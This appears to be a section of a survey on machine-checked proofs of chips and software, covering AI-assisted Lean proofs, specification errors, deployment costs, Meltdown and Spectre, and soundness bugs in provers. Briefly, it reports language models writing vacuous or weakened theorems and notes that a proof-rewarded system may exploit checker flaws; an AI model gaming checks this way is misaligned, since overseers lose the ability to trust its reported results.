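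The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started work on formally verifying x86 binaries in mid-September 2026. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about an x86 program's run under Linux, from loading to exit. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind for a program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

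Much of the difficulty lies in code that the programmer never sees. Before a C program's own code begins, glibc prepares memory and picks the fastest version of various routines for the processor. On x86 this start-up phase typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as it does on RISC-V with musl, the simpler C library in Anthropic's project. Both libraries contain a routine that compares two pieces of text, but the versions are very different:

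| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on Zellic's x86 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Places where it can return | 1 | 12 |

The glibc version also uses AVX-512, a set of instructions that process 64 bytes at a time. glibc calls this routine during start-up, so the verifiers had to reason about it even for a very simple program.

The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may also crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing, such as what it can print. The theorem assumes one particular processor, a Linux kernel on which requests for memory never fail, and no interference from outside the process. The two projects therefore have most of the same gaps. For example, neither covers threads or libraries loaded at run time. The x86 result covers far fewer programs than Anthropic's,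 but it applies to a machine much closer to the ones people use.

### Chip designs: Aristotle

The company Harmonic applies the same approach to hardware. Its tool Aristotle translates Verilog or C into Lean, searches for a proof with a language model, and has Lean check each step. Harmonic's *Aristotle* describes the translator as deterministic and free of AI. The user can write properties as assertions in the code or describe them in English, in which case the AI writes the theorem. Aristotle reports each property as proved, refuted, or unresolved, and each refutation includes an input that engineers can replay on their design.

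Harmonic reports that Aristotle found bugs that take about 110,000 clock cycles to appear, in the hardest block of a design by the chip company Tensordyne. Such bugs are hard to find with other methods. Suppose a circuit adds one entry to a buffer in every busy cycle, and a mistake lets it write past the end once the buffer holds 110,000 entries. Simulation exposes the bug only if some test keeps the circuit busy for that long. A model checker that searches forward one cycle at a time has to handle 110,000 linked copies of the circuit to reach the bug.

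An inductive proof deals with a single cycle. The invariant is that the count never exceeds 110,000:

```
before the cycle:  count ≤ 110,000
after the cycle:   count + 1 ≤ 110,000 ?
```

The inductive step fails when the count is exactly 110,000, so the prover finds the suspicious state immediately. But an inductive step can also fail on a state that never occurs, so someone must still show that the real circuit can reach this one. A replayable counterexample shows that it can.

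Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at Tensordyne, says in a testimonial for Harmonic that its tool is "nearly fire-and-forget" and also flags ambiguities in Tensordyne's written specifications. Harmonic also reports producing a version of LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic on large integers, that is 31% to 38% faster and meets the same specification as the original. Oracle had similarly used proofs to shrink its division hardware. Harmonic selected the Tensordyne and LibTomMath examples, so they can't be used to judge how often its tool leaves a property unresolved.

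### Reusable lemmas for circuits

*CircuitProver* reports a more systematic test on 63 verification tasks. The designs are written in Chisel, a hardware language in which one description can generate circuits of any width. A fixed program translates each design into Lean, and a language model then turns the English specification into theorems and proves them. A proof counts only if Lean accepts the complete file, with no unproved steps or added axioms.

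The system completed all 63 proof tasks. A plain language-model agent without the workflow completed 58 (92.1%) but needed twice as many rounds of attempts on average. Most of the system's ability therefore comes from the model itself. Keeping lemmas from earlier proofs made later proofs 16.3% shorter and 23.2% faster to complete.

One reusable lemma concerns the carry-skip adder, which divides the numbers into blocks. If the incoming carry would simply pass through every position of a block, the circuit sends it straight to the next block. This saves time but makes the circuit harder to reason about than the ripple-carry adder in the second section. The lemma ignores how a block produces its carry. Let each block have *w* bits, let A_i, B_i and S_i be the values of block *i* in the two inputs and the sum, and let c_i be the carry into it. If every block satisfies

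```
S_i + 2^w · c_(i+1) = A_i + B_i + c_i
```

then the whole adder with *k* blocks satisfies

```
S + 2^(k·w) · c_k = A + B + c_0
```

For example, 7 + 6 can be computed in two blocks of two bits. In base 4, 7 has the digits 1 and 3, and 6 has the digits 1 and 2. The lower block adds 3 and 2 to get 5, so it outputs 1 and carries 1. The upper block adds 1, 1 and the carry to get 3. The result is 3·4 + 1 = 13. The proof is by induction on the number of blocks and uses the same algebra as before. The lemma applies to any other design built from blocks that satisfy the first equation, whereas the ripple-carry theorem applied to only one circuit.

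To check the translation into Lean, the researchers ran the Chisel design and the Lean model on every possible input at small widths. A 4-bit adder with an incoming carry, for example, has only 512 inputs. A translation error that appears only at larger widths could escape this check. The benchmark also leans towards problems that theorem provers already handled well. Of its 63 tasks, 34 cover arithmetic and only 9 cover memory, which Centaur's proofs largely left out.

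### From writing proofs to writing specifications

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that once proofs are easy to produce, the main worry becomes mistakes in the theorem statements and the models of the program. A prover cannot check whether the definitions describe the real program or whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

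In one benchmark, specifications written by language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. One specification modeled ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers and has them vote for a leader. If a server votes for B and then changes its vote to C, the real code overwrites the first vote. The specification keeps votes in a set, so both remain. Any proof about this specification would therefore be about a different voting system.

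The theorem itself can also go wrong. Another benchmark asked language models to formalise a deliberately false claim, that 3^x = 5 implies 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One model wrote:

```
if x is a natural number and 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51
```

A theorem that assumes 3^x = 5 for some natural number x is vacuously true, because no such x exists, and Lean accepts a proof of it. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which a model produced graduate-level mathematical statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. They point out that a system rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement when it encounters a bug.

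Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the effort required to write a proof used to serve as quality control. People who heard that seL4 or CompCert was verified could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because researchers had spent years on it and risked their reputations, and others had reviewed it. When a model can write millions of lines of proof, the existence of a proof no longer gives that assurance. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

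A more specific property can require a lot of specification, as in Google DeepMind's proof about the messaging software Signal. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read older messages. Stating such properties requires defining what an attacker can do and which keys the attacker may learn, and when. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs about 64-bit Arm machine code, while the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, mentions only "over three million".

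A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then worked on the proofs without help. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but about three times the length of seL4's C code. The theorems cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out.

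### Properties that many programs share

The 123-library project largely avoids this burden. All 239 theorems state the same property, that the program exits normally, and the existing fuzz tests determine which code each theorem covers. A reviewer can study the general statement and the machine model once, then apply them to any number of programs. Leip makes this argument for the x86 work, where the checker and the machine model require only a one-time effort. Proving facts about the compiled binary also removes the risk that a language model misreads the source code, which was the problem with ZooKeeper.

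For translation tasks, Theorem automatically generates a specification from the original code, requiring the translation to behave the same way, whatever the code's purpose. This approach would also work for any new version of a program that is meant to behave like the old one, such as Harmonic's faster arithmetic library.

Sharing a model also means that an error in the description of RISC-V or Linux could undermine all 239 theorems at once. Keles considers this trusted part still "huge". But carefully testing a shared model against real machines, as with Goel's x86 model, is far more worthwhile than testing a model written for a single program.

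The harder limit is that many serious bugs never cause a crash. For example, a login program that accepts every password still exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as conflicts with the unwritten rules for how software should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write down who should be allowed in before a proof can rule out the faulty login.

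## What the deployments cost, where they stopped and what they left unproved

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) notes that people still disagree about whether machine-checked proof is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. The table compares nine of the deployments and counts every bug found during the verification work, whether or not a proof exposed it.

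| Project and theorem | Size | Effort | Time to rerun | Bugs found | Outside the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola CAP: hazard test and two programs | 252 visible registers | Over 8 person-years for the whole project | Unknown | Some, through co-simulation | Nearly all the circuits |
| AMD K5: division | 32 assignments | 9 weeks, one person full-time | 2 hours | None | Adder, multiplier, rounder, infinities |
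| AMD Athlon: multiplication, division, square root | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2 | Match between the model and the RTL |
| AAMP7G: separation of partitions | 3,000-line model | Unknown | 4 hours | Unknown | Timing, start-up, match between model and microcode |
| Centaur: floating-point addition | 33,700 lines of Verilog | Unknown | 75 minutes | 2 | Memory access, scheduling |
| Oracle: division and square root | Secret | Unknown | Hours | Accounts differ | Wiring of some large blocks |
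| seL4: C code meets its specification | 8,700 lines of C | 20 person-years | Unknown | 144 in the C code | Start-up, multiple cores, timing |
| Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine: correctness and isolation | 330,000 lines of models and proofs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Rust compiler, scheduling of virtual machines |
| 123 open-source libraries: normal exit | 239 test programs | A few weeks, 15 signatories | Unknown | Hundreds | Threads, other processors, bugs that cause no crash |

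Effort figures are available for only four of the nine projects. The bug counts are not comparable because AMD had already tested the Athlon heavily, whereas seL4's C code had seen little use.

The first proof in a new area usually costs much more than later ones, as the Motorola and AAMP-FV projects showed. Miller reports that supporting libraries were the most expensive part of the AAMP7G verification, and that Rockwell Collins reused them in later projects at much lower cost. A company that judges the method by its first trial will therefore overestimate the long-term cost.

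### Staff, tools and upkeep

Moore and Heule heard industrial users complain most often that ACL2 is slow, and next that it is inconvenient as a scripting language and lacks graphics. The last two complaints are mostly about ACL2 as a programming language, and they reflect how companies use it. Centaur also used ACL2 programs to display the design, search it for suspicious code and trace its clock signals. An engineer with a quick question about the design wants a short script and perhaps a picture. Centaur had to build its own web-based browser to show the module hierarchy as a graph.

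Trained people are harder to find than software. A company that builds its own tools generally needs engineers with doctorates, according to Slobodová and colleagues. Oracle recruited a graduate of Hunt's group to start its project. Members of Centaur's small team believed in 2011 that no other company invested more in formal verification relative to its size. Hunt says that developing just the program for reading Verilog took several person-years.

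Model checkers are easier to learn. Miller found that engineers at Rockwell Collins could use one effectively after a couple of days of training, with some continuing help. One group developed software that decides which flight information appears on which cockpit display. By the end of the project, they were writing their own properties and checking them after every design change.

A proof also has to be kept up to date. Suppose a lemma states that a certain wire carries the sum of two inputs one cycle after they arrive. If a designer spreads the addition over two cycles to allow a faster clock, the lemma becomes false, even though the unit still computes correct results. A theorem that covers only the unit's inputs and final outputs would need at most a new cycle count.

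Slobodová and colleagues considered AMD's multiplier proofs the most rigorous in the industry, but suspected that they would be hard to adapt when a design changed because they depended on a huge number of low-level lemmas. AMD had not published evidence either way. Seidel's later experience with a second copy of an AMD multiplier was better than that suspicion would suggest.

Centaur avoided much of this work by using automatic procedures to rederive most of the internal details after each change. Such automation helps less when a change breaks an invariant, as happened when seL4's developers added single-use capabilities.

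### Why invariants limit the scale

Most of the proofs in the table are about arithmetic, microcode or small kernels. An arithmetic unit usually receives its operands, works for a fixed number of cycles and delivers a result, which a verifier can compare with a formula. The next action of a cache or an instruction scheduler, however, can depend on anything that has happened since the chip started, so a proof about such a component needs an invariant that excludes unreachable states.

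The property that people care about is often too weak to serve as the invariant. Take a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 2 in every cycle, and returns to 0 after 6. It never reaches 5. But induction on "the counter is not 5" fails, because 3 is not 5 and adding 2 to 3 gives 5. The verifier has to find a stronger property, here that the counter is even, and check three conditions:

```
It holds at the start:     0 is even.
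It implies the goal:       an even number is not 5.
Every step preserves it:   if x is even, the next value is even.
```

Some model checkers can find the stronger property automatically. Centaur was using one in 2011 and planned to have ACL2 check these three conditions for each answer.

For a whole processor, the invariant has to relate many parts of the machine. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* gives examples from a small model that executes instructions out of order. The model keeps unfinished instructions in a buffer, and each entry must have a unique identification number. If two entries shared a number, a result could go to the wrong instruction. If it starts in an impossible state like this, the model can get stuck, load wrong values or complete instructions that are not in the program. Writing down all the necessary relations takes someone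 who knows the design thoroughly, and redesigning the buffer can change them.

The paper proposes a way to avoid most of this work. The model records when each unfinished instruction entered the pipeline and which resources it used. To test a state, the method discards the unfinished instructions, executes them again according to the record, and checks whether the same state returns. The replay is short because the pipeline holds a limited number of instructions. Every state that can occur passes this test, and perhaps some others do too. The model has only 12 registers and room for 19 unfinished instructions, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a commercial processor.

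A design's size can make even simple questions hard to answer. Centaur's designers wanted to know whether all the clock signals entering a unit switch on and off together. In 2011 the team's tools could not symbolically simulate the whole processor, which was the obvious method, so the verifiers separated the clock circuits from the rest of the design and replaced some troublesome modules by hand. Hunt expected future designs to exceed 10 million lines of Verilog once they included input, output and networking. He also expected some proofs to need thousands of processor hours.

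Another problem is that many industrial systems consist of components that each run on their own clock and exchange messages over a network. Two flight computers, for example, may learn of the same sensor failure at slightly different times and briefly disagree about which is in charge. Miller wrote that formal verification seemed limited to individual components or to a single aspect of such a system.

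### Automatic tools and the proofs that join their results

According to Hunt, companies rely mainly on automatic equivalence checking and model checking. Miller's cockpit-display project shows what model checking can do. One component had about 1.5 × 10^37 reachable states. The team checked 563 properties of the software and found 98 errors in early versions. The software suited a model checker because every variable was either Boolean or limited to a few named values.

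A component that calculated positions for an aircraft's control surfaces was much harder to check, because it used floating-point numbers throughout. It was also so large that the team had to check it in pieces. The team converted the floating-point numbers to integers, which lost precision, so a successful check did not guarantee that the original component was correct. The team still found five design errors.

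In that project, people showed by hand that the pieces covered the whole, because there was no budget for trying a theorem prover. Such an argument can easily miss a case. For example, if one result covers shifts of fewer than 64 places and another covers shifts of more than 64, a shift of exactly 64 remains unchecked. A theorem prover could not derive the general result from these two.

Slobodová and colleagues write that Intel's multiplier proofs used a light theorem prover only loosely connected to the simulator, and that they knew of no mechanical prover used in IBM's.

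Automatic tools can also produce inconclusive results. Centaur's designers used a commercial program to compare transistor circuits with the RTL, but it often switched to random simulation after a few symbolic steps. If it then reported no difference, the designers could not tell whether the circuits were equivalent or the tests had missed a difference.

### Correct results and leaked secrets

Even a complete proof is about a model of the machine, so chips still need testing to check that they match the verified design. The FM9001 theorem covered the design down to its gates, but a factory can still produce a chip with a wire permanently stuck at 0. If that wire carries an adder's lowest carry, the chip adds 1 and 2 correctly but gets 1 + 1 wrong. Hunt reports that the test inputs for the FM9001 detected all but one of the possible faults of this kind.

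A model can also leave out something that an attacker is able to observe. The Meltdown attack uses two instructions, shown here in simplified form:

```
a = memory[k]        k is an operating-system address that the program may not read
b = memory[t + a]    t is the start of a table that belongs to the program
```

Suppose the secret byte at *k* is 42. On a vulnerable processor, the attack works as follows:

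1. The processor fetches the 42 while it is still checking whether the program may read it.
2. To save time, it starts the second instruction with this value and loads table entry 42, which puts a copy of that entry in the cache.
3. The permission check fails. The processor discards both results and raises an exception, so *a* and *b* keep their old values.
4. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 table entries. Entry 42 is the fastest because it is the only one in the cache.

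Meltdown could read protected memory at about 500 kilobytes per second. Yet the processor raised an exception and left the registers unchanged, as its instruction set requires. The one-step equation from the opening section still holds, because *project* leaves out the cache.

Spectre exploits a guess about a branch. The program under attack contains code such as:

```
if x < size:
    y = table2[table1[x]]
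```

The attacker first supplies many values of *x* that pass the test, so the processor starts to predict that the test will pass. The attacker then supplies an *x* that is too large. Acting on its prediction, the processor reads a secret beyond the end of *table1* and uses it to choose which entry of *table2* to load. When the test fails, the processor discards the result, but the entry stays in the cache.

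### A definition of correctness that includes the cache

*Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* makes the cache visible by adding an imaginary instruction, *in-cache*, to the instruction set. In the hardware model, in-cache(*k*) reports whether address *k* is in the cache. The specification allows either answer if the program may access *k*, so designers can organise the cache as they like. For any other address, it allows only "no".

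The hardware is then correct if it refines the specification, with an allowance for completing several instructions in one cycle. Meltdown violates this condition because its first instruction brings the forbidden address *k* into the cache. The hardware then returns "yes" where the specification permits only "no".

This definition does not catch Spectre, which reads only memory that the program under attack is allowed to access. The specification also cannot simply forbid the processor from loading data that no instruction has requested. Processors are designed to prefetch data in this way because a program that reads address 100 will often read 101 and 102 soon afterwards.

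The designer therefore has to state which changes to the cache each step is meant to cause. In this example, completing a read of address 100 authorises the processor to load 100, 101 and 102. The additional condition is:

```
cache after the step = cache before the step, with the authorised changes applied
```

If a discarded instruction has also loaded address 542, the two sides differ and the processor fails the condition. The designer could still permit changes that should be forbidden, so someone has to review the list.

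Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios tried their definitions on a deliberately vulnerable processor model in ACL2s, an extension of ACL2. They tested the conditions on automatically generated states and found violations that correspond to both attacks. The tests also exposed 23 ordinary bugs in the models, including branches that jumped to the wrong place. The researchers did not prove or refute the conditions for a real chip.

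A version of the models without the *in-cache* instruction showed no leaks. This is weak evidence that a repaired processor would pass, because removing the instruction only removed the means of observing the cache. The definitions cover only leaks through the cache, and other channels are left to future work.

Other researchers compare two runs of the hardware that differ only in their secrets, much as the AAMP7G proof compared two states. One such method, UPEC, found previously unknown bugs in open-source RISC-V processors. These methods assume the processor otherwise computes correct results, whereas the refinement condition requires it to.

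### Bugs around verified software

Fewer studies have looked for bugs in software after its verification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
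| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could lead IronFleet's tools to accept an incorrect program |
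| Protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | |

Networks sometimes deliver a message twice. If the message is a request to withdraw $10, the server must recognise the duplicate or it will withdraw $20. IronFleet's code did recognise duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the proof did not cover this feature and did not consider it part of the property they had set out to prove.

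One server crash happened in code generated from a verified program. Verdi used a recursive function to list the entries that another server had missed. If that server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the recursion overflowed the call stack, which the proof had treated as unlimited.

Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified research prototypes for more than eight months, looking specifically for protocol errors. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many. This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied, though three prototypes are a small sample. Most of the bugs they did find involved a few hundred lines of connecting code, which makes targeted testing practical. Their own test tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

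A 2026 test had a similar result. AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than one gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent then ran about 105 million fuzz tests on it. The tests exposed no memory errors in the program's own code, but found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

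One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The other was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*, calculated with 64-bit arithmetic. For the largest possible *n* the sum is too big and wraps around:

```
24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which is stored as 23
```

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug. The known defects in seL4 since 2009 have likewise been in unverified code or in parts the proof assumed were correct, such as cache management.

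### When the prover is wrong

A proof also depends on the program that checks it. A soundness bug lets a prover accept a false statement. ACL2's developers describe two that affected version 2.6 and several earlier releases. One was in code that checked whether the order of a function's two inputs matters. The code looked for a proved rule of the form f(u, v) = f(v, u) but didn't check that *u* and *v* were variables. This is like concluding from 2^4 = 4^2 that 2^3 = 3^2, or 8 = 9. Rob Sumners found the bug and sent the developers a short proof of a false statement.

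Lean, like Rocq, relies on a small kernel, so errors in the rest of the system should matter less. But in 2026 several people found soundness bugs in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describe one that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator, which Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, was not vulnerable.

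The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of an error in how its kernel handled certain data types. According to skybrian's excerpts from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

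This bug could also get past comparator. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have it. But the Lean Language Reference's notes for *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* report that Kumar constructed a single proof that exploited both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had only recently fixed the nanoda bug. A second checker is therefore good protection against accidental errors, but less reliable against someone who can study both programs.

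The Lean Language Reference's notes for *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents another, in which the kernel could wrongly treat two different expressions as equal because they had the same hash, a short number calculated from each expression. Rechecking the saved proof with the affected kernel repeated the error, but kernels that worked out the relevant rules independently rejected the proof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a further flaw with a bogus proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked.

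No deployment is known to have relied on a false theorem that a prover accepted because of a soundness bug. People are unlikely to write by mistake the strange definitions that trigger such a bug. A language model that tries anything the checker will accept is more likely to write them, so independent checking matters more for the proofs described in the previous section.

Lean's developers responded with more internal checks and plans to support more independent kernels. But rerunning a very long proof can take a lot of computing resources. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean about Fermat's Last Theorem. The check ran out of memory and could be finished only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

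ACL2 has no small kernel, so its users have to trust much more of the prover's code than users of provers that have one. They rely on its long use by many groups, and on verified checkers for the results of outside tools such as SAT solvers. Co-simulation does not reduce the need for this trust, because it tests the model and not the proof.

### Errors that testing had missed

Supporters of formal verification reply that it finds errors that other methods miss. Miller describes an unusually direct comparison, sponsored by the US Air Force, in which two teams independently examined software that manages backup systems in an unmanned aircraft. The team that used a model checker found 12 errors. The team that wrote tests found none, although it spent almost 50% more time.

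The result is less one-sided than it sounds. The tests were not a full test programme, and none of the errors fell into the two categories that can affect flight safety. Three of the 12 errors concerned features the developers had not yet added, two led to changes in the requirements, and one was a duplicate. The trial also used model checking, which is cheaper than the theorem proving used for most projects in the table.

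For theorem proving, the best evidence comes from the bugs in AMD's Athlon and Centaur's adder, because both designs had already passed extensive tests.

The adder bug that affected only a few pairs of operands probably had little practical importance, though. At a billion random additions a second, one of those pairs would come up about once in 10^31 years, whereas random divisions at the same rate would trigger the Pentium flaw about every nine seconds. Real programs do not choose operands at random, but the bug would still have been very unlikely to cause harm.

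Miller still recommends testing alongside formal verification, because only tests of the finished product can show that it works on its real hardware and in its real surroundings.
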